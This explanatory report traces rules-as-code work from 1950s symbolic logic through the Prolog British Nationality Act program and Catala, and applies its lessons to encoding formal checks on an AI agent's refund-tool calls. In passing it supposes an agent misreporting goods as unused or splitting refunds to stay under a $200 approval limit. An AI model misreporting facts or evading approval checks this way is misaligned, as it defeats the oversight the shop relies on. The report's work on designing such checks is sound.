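# What rules-as-code projects teach about writing formal constraints for AI agents

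## Encoded laws and formal constraints on AI agents: the background

Rules as code is the practice of publishing or drafting legislation, regulation or policy in a form that computers can execute. Lawyers and computer scientists have worked towards it since the 1950s, and governments began pursuing it seriously in the late 2010s, led by New Zealand and France. More recently, companies have begun to use AI agents under written policies. An agent here is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email or refunding a payment. The companies want software that stops an agent from breaking the policy, which requires writing the policy in a formal language. Someone therefore has to decide what the policy's ordinary sentences mean and express them in a form a machine can apply, as people who encode statutes have done for four decades.

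### What it means to encode a rule

Take an invented rule from a bus company: "Residents aged 65 or over travel free." A programmer who wants a computer to apply it starts by splitting the sentence into statements that are either true or false of a given person. "Maria is a resident" is one, and "Maria is aged 65 or over" is another. A basic statement of this kind, which the encoding does not break down further, is an atom. The programmer then arranges the pieces into conditions and a conclusion, with a letter standing for any person at all:

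```
x travels free
  if x is a resident
  and x is aged 65 or over
```

The facts of a case are entered separately from the rules. Suppose the computer has recorded that Maria is a resident and is over 65, and a clerk asks whether she travels free. The program looks for a rule with that conclusion, checks each condition against the facts, and returns yes because both are met. It can also print the rule and facts it used, which is a large part of the appeal for anyone who has to explain a decision.

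The programmer decides where to stop splitting. "Aged 65 or over" can stay an atom that a clerk confirms by ticking a box, or another rule can work it out from a date of birth and a date of travel. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) replaced each concept that the Act defines with simpler ones until only undefined concepts remained, and their program asked the user about those.

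"Resident" is harder to encode. The bus company's sentence doesn't specify whether a student who lives in the town only during term counts, so the programmer has to pick an answer or leave the matter to a person. An encoding therefore includes both a version of a rule in a formal language and the choices its writer made about the rule's meaning. Two programmers can both write bug-free code and still disagree about the student. Their disagreement is about fidelity, the agreement between an encoding's results and the meaning of the source text. Fidelity is distinct from freedom from programming errors and much harder to check.

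### What a formal constraint on an agent is

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model writes a tool call, giving the tool's name and the details (which order, how much), and the surrounding software runs it. A formal constraint is a machine-checked condition that an agent's action must satisfy before the software carries it out. The checker can permit the proposed call, block it, or refer it to a person.

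AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent platform, contains a real constraint on a refund tool, written in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation rules. The constraint permits a refund only when the user's name is John and the amount is under $500. Like the bus rule, it has two conditions, a conclusion (permission), and facts that arrive with each request. Rules that refer a decision to a person are just as ordinary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write "ask" rules alongside "allow" and "deny" rules. An ask rule makes the software stop and request confirmation each time the agent tries to use the tool in question.

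This enforcement does not depend on the model's good behaviour. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, for any reason. The checker examines the attempted action and the recorded events that may have influenced it, without needing to establish why the model attempted it. An instruction in the model's prompt, by contrast, has an effect only if the model follows it.

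But the guarantee covers only the policy as encoded. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the formal policy faithfully represents what the user intended, and they don't promise to prevent unsafe actions that the policy permits. The guarantee's value therefore depends mostly on how faithful the encoding is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a strict test of this, in which the text and the formal policy must agree on whether to authorise an action in every state that the deployment can reach. Most existing systems use a language model for the translation and never run such a test, and whether anyone can make the test reliable is still an open question.

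A faulty constraint stops an agent's work, or lets the wrong work through, as soon as the agent acts, whereas a faulty benefits calculator gives a wrong answer that somebody may later catch. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model translated customer-service policies into constraints. It turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past it.

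### From symbolic logic to language models

The idea predates the computers that could use it. In *Symbolic Logic*, Allen (1957) argued that much litigation over statutes, contracts and wills arises because drafters fail to convey what they mean. Allen proposed that drafters break a sentence into its elements, rearrange them as an "if … then" statement, find the logical pattern, and rewrite the sentence in a layout that shows it. For example, when a statute says that a legal consequence follows if a certain fact holds, it may be unclear whether the consequence follows *only* from that fact, and courts had ruled both ways. Allen's layout used one horizontal line for "if" and two for "if and only if", and kept plain prose for legislatures that wanted to leave the point open. By Allen's count, a sentence with two conditions and two consequences could mean any of twenty different pairs of simpler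 rules. Allen aimed to remove inadvertent ambiguity, but accepted that drafters are sometimes vague on purpose.

Computer programs came twenty years later. In 1977 L. Thorne McCarty published a paper on TAXMAN, a system that reasoned about American corporate tax law. Rissland, Ashley and Loui count it as a landmark in *AI and Law*, their short history of the field. In *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant*, McCarty (1980) explained why an early program should tackle corporate tax, even though most lawyers find it forbidding. Corporate tax involves only a few kinds of facts, such as companies issuing securities, transferring property and paying dividends. A first-year assault case looks simple to law students only because they already know how people injure one another, which a program does not.

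Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues at Imperial College London wrote the program that later work cites most often. They translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They had a first version in the summer of 1983, showed it in January 1984 to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act, and published their account in 1986. The program was an experiment to test whether this kind of logic could express legislation. They never meant it for officials to use when dealing with the public, and they ran only a limited number of test cases through it.

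Other groups were building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a case, for practical use. By 1981 Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson at the RAND Corporation had built one for settling product liability claims. Rissland and colleagues report that the RAND and Imperial teams met similar difficulties, among them vague legal terms, negation and exceptions. Despite these difficulties, a large collaborative project applied Prolog to British welfare benefits law, and by the mid-1990s public agencies, especially in the Netherlands and Australia, had working systems that used these techniques. Much of the research had meanwhile moved away from rules. Anne Gardner's 1984 dissertation at Stanford dealt with what happens "when the rules run out", and a growing community of researchers turned to reasoning from past cases.

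Governments revived the subject for a different reason, the cost of turning each new law into software. In early 2018, New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab brought nine people together for three weeks to test their ideas on two existing statutes. The team included business-rules specialists from the tax department, two legislative drafters, a policy analyst and a borrowed software developer. The lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* is widely quoted for its finding that machine-consumable rules are hard to produce when the policy and legislation were not written with that output in mind, which is a problem for anyone encoding an old rulebook. The team also concluded that some legislation is unsuitable for encoding.

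The OECD's *Cracking the Code* brought the idea to other governments in 2020. It proposed that governments issue an official version of some rules for machines to use, alongside the natural-language text, so that banks, employers and agencies would no longer each have to make their own translation. Catala, a programming language first designed for French tax law, followed in 2021. Its users put each piece of code directly beside the legal text it translates. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* describes how a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. Diver also notes that there is still no agreement on what "rules as code" covers, since some people use it to mean a way of drafting and others a product.

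People did all of this slowly, by hand. The OECD wrote in 2020 that no existing tool could turn legislation into code automatically with one-to-one accuracy. Language models made automatic translation more reasonable to attempt. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation were rated equal to or better than versions made by people, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the figure is now old. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) covers translating legal provisions into executable Python. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model did best on tax cases when it translated the case and some of the rules into a logic program without seeing any worked examples.

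In 2026 the technique reached agents as a commercial product. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that converts natural-language policies to Cedar and checks each of an agent's tool requests against them. In June, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) applied a similar translation to an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent. It covered more of the policy than earlier researchers, who had written constraints for 23 of the rules by hand. Producing an encoding has become much easier than knowing whether it is the right one.

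### Three questions that every encoding raises

Interpretive authority is the recognised power to settle what a rule means when readings differ. Somebody must hold it before anyone can call an encoding right or wrong. Candidates include the programmer, the body that issued the text, and a court or other referee.

Diver quotes Francis Bennion, a British authority on legislation, for the traditional view that only a court can authoritatively declare what a statute means. Neither the drafter nor the minister who promoted it can do so. On that view, an encoding by anyone else is one interpretation among several. It is less obvious who has that authority over a company's own policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that constraints the deploying organisation writes alone may fix what an agent can reach, but leave open whose authority it acts under.

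Some legal terms, such as "reasonable excuse" and "good character", are open-textured, meaning that nobody can fix in advance how they will apply in every future case. Whoever encodes such a term must replace it with precise tests, keep it as an atom for a person to answer, or leave the rule out of the code.

McCarty said lawyers commonly accept that the most important legal rules have boundaries that people build and rebuild as they apply them. Allen observed that drafters choose vague words like "reasonable" to keep a rule flexible, and an encoding that gives such a word a fixed meaning removes flexibility that the drafter wanted.

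Code also has to be kept up to date as rules change. A rule changes when its author amends it, or when a court or a manager starts to interpret the same words differently, but the code applies the old version until somebody edits it. Maintainers have to find and correct every piece of code that depends on the changed rule before it is used to decide another case.

The New Zealand team traced how this goes wrong in practice. Policy staff and drafters make a change, rules analysts and lawyers restate it in their own terms, and developers restate it again in code, so "Change A" reaches the business system as "Change A3". Diver warns that an outdated encoding is "never listening", a play on the old legal maxim that a statute is "always speaking" because courts can adapt its words to new circumstances.

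### A constructed example policy

A usage policy specifies in natural language what an AI agent may, must and must not do. The rest of this report uses the invented policy below as its worked example. It governs an agent that answers refund requests for an online shop and can call a refund tool.

1. "An order may be refunded within 30 days of delivery if the goods are unused, or if they are defective."
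2. "Personalised goods are not refundable, except where the seller made the error."
3. "Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval."
4. "A late request may be accepted where the customer has a reasonable excuse."

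## Choosing which rules to encode

Someone must first decide which of the shop's four clauses to write in a formal language. The legal projects faced the same choice with whole statutes, and the best-known ones picked law that was easy to encode. A method that works on citizenship or family benefits may therefore do badly on a rule about reasonable excuses.

### Law that suited the method

Sergot and colleagues wanted to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases, which they regarded as a much smaller job than simulating legal reasoning. They chose the British Nationality Act, which made that job feasible. Most of the Act defines who is a British citizen and how a person becomes one, and it depends relatively little on other statutes. It had also come into force only in January 1983, so there was no case law to consider when the team began that summer.

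The position of a vague term in a rule matters at least as much as its presence. The Act does contain vague phrases, such as "good character", but only at the lowest level of detail. Higher up, citizenship depends on dates, places of birth and parents' status, so the team could leave the vague phrases as atoms and still encode nearly everything above them. If the Act had said that a person becomes a citizen "where it is fair", there would have been almost nothing to encode.

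Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into roughly 500 rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. Those pages set out the four categories of citizenship, along with the definitions and schedules they rely on. The rest consisted mostly of amendments to other Acts, repeals, offences and decisions left to the Secretary of State's discretion. A program that works out whether someone is a citizen loses little by omitting most of this material, since provisions such as repeals don't affect the answer.

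Discretion was harder to exclude. One provision allows the Secretary of State to extend a twelve-month limit to six years in the special circumstances of a particular case. The team wrote one rule for the standard case and another that applies the longer limit, with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it. The program works out what follows once that decision has been made, but does not try to predict it. This is enough for a person checking their citizenship, but it does not help the Secretary of State decide.

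The Act was also less self-contained than it looked. Some of its conditions depend on who had the "right of abode" under the Immigration Act 1971, and the team left that question for a human expert or a future encoding of the older Act. COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, objects in its assessment *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* that the program treats the Act as a single instrument, although other law can affect how courts read it, particularly over time. A new Act starts to gather case law once people litigate over it, and a company's new refund policy will similarly soon gather rulings from supervisors that its text doesn't contain.

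The Catala language has a narrower target. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko accept that people often dispute what law means, and limit their claim to areas that leave little room for interpretation and in effect describe a computation. They call such laws "algorithms in disguise", in a passage quoted in COHUBICOL's *Catala*. Tax and benefits are the usual examples, because the rules calculate a sum of money from a household's circumstances. When they encoded part of French family benefits law in Catala, the program gave the same amounts as the state's official online calculator. This is a useful check, but the calculator is also an encoding of the law, so both could contain the same mistake. The COHUBICOL reviewers worry that people will use Catala on law too complex or ambiguous for it.

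Others make a similar distinction. *Rules as code* (Wong, 2020), a guide for people planning such projects, covers only "relatively black-and-white" legislation and regulations, such as a limit of 2.5 storeys on a house. It excludes principles that judges developed, such as the maxim that anyone seeking equitable relief must come with clean hands. The New Zealand lab had also concluded that some legislation was unsuitable for encoding, and the OECD proposed official code for only some rules.

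### Drawing the line inside a sentence

Matthew Waddington drafts legislation for Jersey and leads its Computer-Readable Legislation Project. In an interview with Soni and Adithya, in *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*, he separates a provision's logical structure from the meanings of its words, rather than starting by dividing laws into suitable and unsuitable ones. The Jersey office wants a computer to follow the structure, which is the pattern of "if", "and", "or" and "not", while people interpret the words.

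Waddington's example is a law that a farmer must feed their animals. Somebody has to judge whether this person is a farmer, that creature is an animal and this activity is feeding. Anyone who answers yes to all three must accept that the provision applies. Setting out this logic is useful when a rule has exceptions, exceptions to those exceptions and twenty pages of definitions, where even professional drafters get lost, though it looks trivial for one short sentence. On this view, people can encode part of nearly any modern provision but can rarely encode a whole one.

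Replacing a fact with a record makes almost any rule computable, but it also changes the rule. Waddington imagines a law that a household with a dog must display a notice legible from the street. A government could automate it completely by using a dog-licence register to check for the dog and photographs from a mapping company's car to check for the notice. But then a homeowner could face prosecution because a pedestrian was blocking the sign when the car went past. A shop makes the same kind of substitution when it treats "the parcel came back sealed" as proof that "the goods are unused". The substitution may be sensible, but it's a change of policy, and people other than the programmer should know about it.

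Waddington does not object when lawmakers make such substitutions openly. Denmark's government has pressed its policymakers to make rules automatable wherever possible, and Waddington treats that as one legitimate position on a range from full automation to complete human discretion. Social security law usually sits near the automated end. A government could send someone to assess what each family needs, but the visits would never end and different assessors would reach different answers. So lawmakers give every family of a certain size the same amount, and accept that this is unfair to some of them. Long before anyone tried to encode tax and benefit rules, lawmakers had given up individual fairness so that officials could apply the rules in bulk. This helps explain why tax and benefits dominate the successful examples.

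Waddington objects to writing a text that means one thing, encoding an approximation of it, and relying on a judge to correct the difference. If the policy is really to apply a test but let a manager override absurd results, the text should include that override.

### Existing rules or only new ones

Supporters of rules as code also disagree about whether to encode existing law. The blog post *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code* sets out the two positions. The post responds to researchers funded by the New Zealand Law Foundation, who were testing how much of an existing law they could automate.

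One camp wants drafters and programmers to write text and code together. They think encoding imposes discipline on drafting, and that much of the benefit is lost when someone tries to encode an undisciplined text years later. They often prefer the name "Better Rules". The opposing camp agrees that old law is hard to encode but sees this as a reason to try, since each difficulty shows where a law is unclear and might need amending. The post's author suspects that encoding during drafting does produce better results, but points out that showing this requires work on old law. Someone could encode an existing Act, write a new text from the encoding, and see whether the new text is easier to turn into software than the old one.

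Waddington favours starting with new law because the drafter can still fix errors in a draft. Drafters in earlier centuries used words such as "and" and "or" less strictly, so anyone who applies formal logic to an old statute will find an error in it somewhere. Programmers tend to assume that somebody will then fix the error, but politicians would have to reopen an Act that has been in force for fifty years, and they usually won't.

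The Imperial team's experience partly supports the other side. They worked from an Act already in force and found less imprecision than they had expected, and they could usually work out the intended meaning easily where they did find it. However, the Act was recent, they had no lawyer working with them to suggest a different reading, and they tried only a limited number of cases. They may have missed some of the ambiguity.

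The dispute matters much less for a company's usage policy, because the company can amend its own text in an afternoon, at least for future orders. It can encode its current policy and rewrite any clause that causes trouble.

The New Zealand researchers and the post's author also disagree about how much of a text to encode. The researchers modelled only the parts they needed to decide whether an application was valid. The post's author would rather encode everything, since nobody knows in advance what other questions people will want the code to answer. For a check on a refund tool, the narrower approach seems the better start, because the check only has to determine whether a refund may go ahead, and somebody must keep each additional rule up to date.

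### Leith's objection

All of this assumes that there are rules to extract. Philip Leith, a legal academic in Belfast who had begun a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981, came to think this assumption was wrong. He attacked the Imperial group in a 1986 paper, *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, and returned to the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010).

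Leith's central claim is that law is agonistic, meaning that legal positions take shape in a contest between two sides. The barristers he and John Morison interviewed valued knowing how to move a case along more than knowing the substantive rules. They worried about whether the client was lying. One thought that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Another described liquor licensing, where earlier cases had defined every word of the statute because businesses with money at stake would pay to argue the smallest point. If law works this way, it has no settled core to write down, as expert-system builders supposed it did, and a list of rules records only one side's position at one moment. Leith imagines two litigants in court, each with a printout supporting their own case.

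Leith also argues that anyone who looks closely at a supposedly working legal expert system will find that people don't use it and that it is little more than boxes to tick. MYCIN, a medical system that advised on antimicrobial drugs, performed well in the laboratory, but doctors didn't use it when it moved to the wards. A sentencing aid for magistrates never got past demonstrations. Leith blames designers who hadn't found out what their users wanted, and doubts that a magistrate who regards sentencing as a matter of personal judgement would welcome a program that structures it.

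Robert Kowalski replied in *The Guardian* in April 1987. Kowalski and Sergot set out their position more fully in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They argue that simple systems containing a single, fixed interpretation of a text can still help with the routine administration of complicated law. For ambiguous or vague law, they propose systems that hold several, possibly conflicting interpretations. They think such systems would also be better for testing proposed legislation and advising citizens.

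This makes Leith partly right. A program that contains one interpretation among several doesn't contain "the law", and Leith can fairly cite a 1982 paper in which Sergot described a logical version of the law as a program "which interprets the law". But the objection is weaker against the more modest position. Officials who process thousands of claims already need a common reading to work from, and writing it as code doesn't require anyone to believe it is the only one possible.

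In a later reply, *Rules as code, the rule of law, and the problem of complex legislation*, Crawford disputes Leith's picture of law. Crawford argues that much modern legislation is already detailed, prescriptive and full of "if, then" conditions, whereas many critics of rules as code imagine statutes as texts that invite careful reasoning. Few people read this legislation. Officials rely on internal guides, and the public relies on what officials and their websites say. Crawford doesn't think this is healthy and asks whether governments should legislate this way at all. But if the legislation already resembles code, less is lost by encoding it than the critics fear.

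### What people built and used

The Nationality Act program was only an experiment, so it can't settle the argument about use. By the end of 1983, its makers could demonstrate about 150 of the 500 rules running on a small computer.

Tax software is better evidence. Wong cites TurboTax, which applies the US tax code to people's returns, and the system behind Singapore's online tax portal. Crawford and Janina Boughey surveyed automated systems that give the public legal information and found tens of them in Australia and the UK, in areas such as social security and business licensing. *Catala: Moving Towards the Future of Legal Expert Systems* opens with the observation that public and private organisations around the world use legal expert systems to compute taxes.

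Leith's claim about use was therefore too broad. Leith's answer is that a series of yes/no questions is only a decision tree, a technique much older than expert systems and at best distantly related to them. The disagreement is thus partly about what counts as success. Leith was right that nobody in the 1980s built a machine that could do a barrister's job, but many organisations built software that applies written rules to large numbers of routine cases, and they still depend on it. Like tax software, a check on a refund tool applies written rules to routine cases.

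The same *Catala* paper reports growing evidence that some of these tax systems may not comply with the law they implement, so widespread use does not prove that a system encodes the law correctly.

The words of the licensing statute in Leith's example may look no harder than those of any other statute, but people contested them because there was money in doing so. In the shop, "unused" will likewise cause little trouble over a $15 T-shirt and a lot over a $1,900 camera. Whoever decides which clauses to encode should therefore read the complaints file as well as the policy.

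### Sorting the refund policy

The Imperial team themselves suggested that an airline might encode its rules for refunding tickets. The shop's policy is a similar case, and the legal projects' experience suggests a way to sort it. Since one clause can mix a date with a matter of opinion, it is better to sort the separate conditions than whole clauses. Each condition falls into one of four classes:

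- **Recorded facts.** Data that the shop already holds and trusts settles the condition, and nobody disputes how to apply it.
- **Fixed reading.** The data exists, but the words allow more than one way of applying it. The condition becomes computable once somebody with the authority to do so picks a reading.
- **Judgement.** Somebody has to look at the goods or weigh an explanation. Code can wait for the answer and then apply it.
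- **Discretion.** Even with every fact settled, the policy leaves someone free to say yes or no. Code can check that the right person made the decision, as the Imperial team's extra condition did for the Secretary of State.

Judgement and discretion are easy to confuse because both involve a person's decision. An inspector who decides that a working kettle is defective has made an error of judgement, but a supervisor who uses their discretion to refuse an exception has made no error, because the policy left the choice to them.

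| Clause | Condition | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "within 30 days of delivery" | Fixed reading | The courier records the date, but the limit may or may not cover defective goods |
| 1 | "unused", "defective" | Judgement | Somebody has to examine the goods |
| 2 | "personalised" | Recorded facts | The order shows whether the customer asked for a name or a picture |
| 2 | "the seller made the error" | Judgement | Somebody compares the order with the item, and may have to settle whose mistake it was |
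| 3 | "above $200" | Recorded facts | The amount is in the tool call |
| 3 | "a supervisor's approval" | Discretion | The policy gives the supervisor no test to apply |
| 4 | "late" | Fixed reading | It depends on how the shop reads the 30-day limit |
| 4 | "a reasonable excuse" | Judgement | Somebody has to weigh the customer's explanation |
| 4 | "may be accepted" | Discretion | The shop can refuse even a good excuse |

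The word "may" also appears in clause 1, where an order "may be refunded". Waddington's office follows the convention that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a law. Clause 1 would then let the shop refuse a refund on unused goods returned the next day, which would surprise most customers. Whoever wrote the policy probably followed no such convention, so this "may" needs a fixed reading too.

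Clause 3 is the obvious place to start, since the checker needs only an amount and a logged approval. But it can be checked from recorded facts alone only if each refund is treated separately. An agent that issues two $150 refunds on one order never exceeds $200 in a single call. If the shop wants to add the refunds together, it has to say so, and the condition then needs a fixed interpretation, as the 30-day limit does.

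The shop needs at least a small rule for clause 4, even though that clause looks like the one to leave out. The rule should send late requests to a person and let the refund through only if that person has accepted the excuse. A checker on a refund tool has to do something with every call, so if the shop encodes clause 1 and omits clause 4, the checker will block every late refund, including the one for a customer who spent the month in hospital. The Imperial team could leave out most of the Secretary of State's discretionary decisions because their program didn't have to answer questions outside its rules.

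## Writing rules and exceptions in a formal language

The shop now has a list of conditions that someone has to join into rules a program can run. This is harder than it looks because Clause 2 contains an exception inside a prohibition, and the policy has no instruction for orders with incomplete records. People who encoded statutes met both problems early, and the languages they designed differ mostly in how they handle exceptions.

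### Section 1(1) and its revisions

Section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act concerns people born in the United Kingdom after commencement, the day the Act took effect (1 January 1983). Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. A basic Prolog rule has exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions, so Sergot and colleagues began with something close to this:

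```
x is a British citizen
  if x was born in the UK
  and the date of x's birth is y
  and y is on or after commencement
  and x has a parent, z
  and z was a British citizen on date y
```

Letters can stand for dates as well as people, and each keeps the same value throughout a rule. Because the date y appears in both the line about the birth and the line about the parent, the parent must be a citizen on the day the child is born.

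This draft leaves out parents who are settled but aren't citizens. To include them, the team added an intermediate condition, "x has a parent who qualifies under 1.1 on date y", with one rule for citizen parents and another for settled parents. An "or" in the text usually becomes two Prolog rules with the same conclusion. The team also had to add the fact that mothers and fathers are parents, which a drafter would consider too obvious to write down.

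The draft stopped working at section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens if a parent becomes a citizen or settles while the child is still a minor. It applies only to children who are not already citizens "by virtue of" subsection (1) or (2). Applying it therefore requires a record of which subsection made someone a citizen, and when, but the draft recorded neither. The team changed the conclusion to "x acquires British citizenship on date y by section 1.1". They then needed another rule, under which a person is a citizen on a given date if they are alive, acquired citizenship on or before that date, and have not lost it in between.

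The Act doesn't state when this kind of citizenship begins, so the team had to choose a date to add. They chose the moment of birth for ordinary cases and the day someone found the baby for abandoned babies, since nobody may know when the baby was born. They admitted that the date for abandoned babies was an approximation, because the Act treats foundlings as if the ordinary conditions held, which suggests that their citizenship begins at birth.

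The word "parent" caused more work. Under section 50(9), a man is the father only of his legitimate children, which the team could handle with a small change to the rule about fathers. But under section 47, a child can become legitimate if the parents marry after the birth, so a man can become the child's father, in the Act's sense, years later. The team had to change "x is a parent of y" to "x is a parent of y on date z" and revise every rule that mentioned parents. Section 48, on children born after a parent's death, needed only a few extra rules.

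The team wrote that how hard a change was depended largely on luck, usually on whether they had happened to choose a convenient form for a condition at the start. They saw no alternative to trial and error, at least for legislation already in force. Programmers can check a program rigorously against a precise specification, but an encoding of a statute is closer to being the specification itself, and nothing more precise exists to check it against.

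The shop has only four clauses, so its programmer can read them all before writing any rules. It also helps to check which conditions can change over time. "Unused" can, because a jacket may be unused when the customer asks for a refund on Monday but used by the time it reaches the warehouse on Friday.

Prolog applies rules backwards, from the conclusion to the conditions. In the team's sample session, a user asks whether Peter, born in May 1983, is a citizen in January 1984. The program tries the rule for section 1(1), which requires a qualifying parent, and prompts the user for the name of Peter's father. The user enters "William". The program must then establish that William was a citizen when Peter was born, so it applies section 11, which covers people who held an older form of citizenship before the Act.

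### When failing to prove something counts as proving it false

The rules so far can only prove statements true, but the rule about being a citizen on a given date requires that the person has not lost citizenship. Prolog handles this with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. The method is sound under the closed-world assumption, which is that whatever is not known to be true is false. People make this assumption when they read a railway timetable and conclude that there is no train at 3.15 because none is listed.

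It works well for section 11. Section 11(1) made people British citizens at commencement if they had been citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies immediately before and had the right of abode. Section 11(2) excludes some of them, with an exception of its own. The team gave the exclusion a separate rule and referred to it in the main one:

```
x becomes a British citizen at commencement
  if x was a citizen of the UK and Colonies just before
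  and x had the right of abode in the UK
  and not [section 11(2) prevents x]
```

If the program can't show that section 11(2) excludes someone, it treats that person as not excluded. Most people would read a general rule followed by a list of exceptions the same way. The method is still in use. *Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) describes a language that looks like ordinary English but runs as a logic program. The paper encodes an exception in a standard financial contract by adding a condition that begins "it is not the case that".

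Section 1(2) is where the method goes wrong. It covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. The law treats such a baby as born in the country to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A direct translation has two negatives, because the baby is a citizen if the program can't show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. Suppose the encoder uses negation as failure for both, and nobody knows who the parents are:

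1. The program tries to show that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails.
2. It concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. It treats this as proof of "the contrary", so section 1(2) doesn't make the baby a citizen.

Parliament wrote the provision to give citizenship to babies whose parents are unknown, but the program denies them citizenship for that very reason.

To fix this, the team replaced the inner negative with a positive statement that somebody would have to establish. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK". For the parents, they wrote a rule that requires someone to identify both and show that neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the baby gets citizenship at once. But the program still had to establish that an identified parent "was not a British citizen". In principle, the team could have defined this by working through every route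 to citizenship, but there were too many, so they made the program ask the user. They called the result not entirely satisfactory but reasonable for most practical purposes.

A new fact can also overturn a conclusion reached this way, so logicians call the reasoning nonmonotonic. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its finding that the child is a citizen. The team found no provision in the Act for this situation and suspected that the drafters hadn't thought of it.

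Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), traced the trouble to the difference between "if" and "only if", the same ambiguity that Allen had found in statutes in 1957. An encoder writes that someone is a citizen *if* certain conditions hold. Negation as failure then adds that the person is a citizen *only if* those conditions hold, whether or not the encoder meant that. Kowalski's remedy was to allow negation as failure only for conditions whose rules someone has explicitly declared complete. Section 37(4) of the Act is such a declaration, since it provides that nobody can have the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject except under the Act.

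### "Would have" and "shall not"

Some conditions concern events that never happened. One provision depends on whether a man became a citizen by descent, or would have if he hadn't died or renounced his citizenship. Sergot and colleagues handled such phrases by writing a second set of rules, such as rules for people who had died before commencement but had met every other requirement. They found the work extremely tedious, because they had to reconstruct the long list of conditions that the drafter had used the phrase to avoid writing out. They thought the main difficulty was working out what the drafter had meant.

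Prohibitions cause a different problem. Under section 40(5), the Secretary of State may not deprive anyone of citizenship unless satisfied that their remaining a citizen is not conducive to the public good. Suppose an encoder writes this as the ordinary rule "if the Secretary of State deprives someone of citizenship, then the Secretary of State is satisfied". The program will then infer from every deprivation that the Secretary of State is satisfied, so, as Kowalski points out, the rule doesn't restrain the Secretary of State.

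Kowalski treats the provision as a constraint, a combination of facts that must never occur. To enforce it, the encoder adds "and the Secretary of State is satisfied" to every rule that permits a deprivation. Clause 3 of the shop's policy has the same form. If the programmer writes it as "when the agent refunds more than $200, a supervisor has approved it", the program can deduce from the refund that a supervisor approved it. The programmer has to make the approval a condition for issuing the refund instead.

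Other prohibitions restrict how the program may use information that users enter. Under section 50(5), nobody counts as ordinarily resident while in the country in breach of the immigration laws. The Act only partly defines "ordinarily resident", so the user has to decide whether someone qualifies and may get it wrong. Kowalski solves this by adding "and not in breach of the immigration laws" wherever a rule relies on ordinary residence, so that a wrong answer has no effect. The shop could protect itself in the same way against an agent that reports goods as unused when the warehouse has logged a stain.

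### Ranking rules that conflict

The general rule for section 11(1) has to mention its exception. This is manageable when the statute points to the exception with a phrase such as "subject to subsection (2)". But drafters often put exceptions several pages after the general rule, and with this method the encoder has to go back and edit the general rule for each one.

Defeasible logic avoids this by letting rules contradict each other and ranking them. A defeasible rule gives a conclusion that normally holds, but another rule can defeat it. The encoder writes the exception as a separate rule with the opposite conclusion and declares that it outranks the general one. The logic also has strict rules, which nothing can defeat, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but can't establish the opposite.

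Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions, and this logic extends defeasible logic with markers for what is obligatory, permitted, prohibited or exempt. An encoder can also chain obligations, so that breaking one triggers a compensating obligation. For example, a shop could encode a promise to refund within five days or else add a voucher.

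Two participants in a study by Witt and colleagues encoded the same exception differently. The provision gives copyright owners an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals, but not for computer programs. One participant wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. The other wrote a general rule, a second rule that denies the right for computer programs, and a line that ranks the second rule above the first. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and the single rule arguably more straightforward. That seems right for one short exception, but separate rules become more useful as exceptions accumulate, because the encoder can add each exception without rewriting the general rule.

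If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, defeasible deontic logic yields no conclusion. This is a cautious choice for a legal adviser. But a checker that controls a refund tool still has to handle the request, so its programmer must decide what happens when the logic yields no conclusion.

### How Catala handles exceptions

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko built exceptions into the Catala language. They noticed that programmers usually list special cases first and finish with a catch-all, while drafters of statutes start with the general case. A Catala programmer can follow the statute's order and write each piece of code beside its legal text. The Catala user guide recommends this layout because it shows which code to change when the text changes.

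*Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* uses section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code as its main example. People who sell their home pay no tax on the profit if they owned it and used it as their main home for at least two of the previous five years. Catala had no built-in length for a year, so the programmers had to define two years themselves. They wrote 730 days because a tax regulation fixes a year at 365 days for this purpose. A later paragraph of section 121 caps the tax-free profit at $250,000, and the next one raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples.

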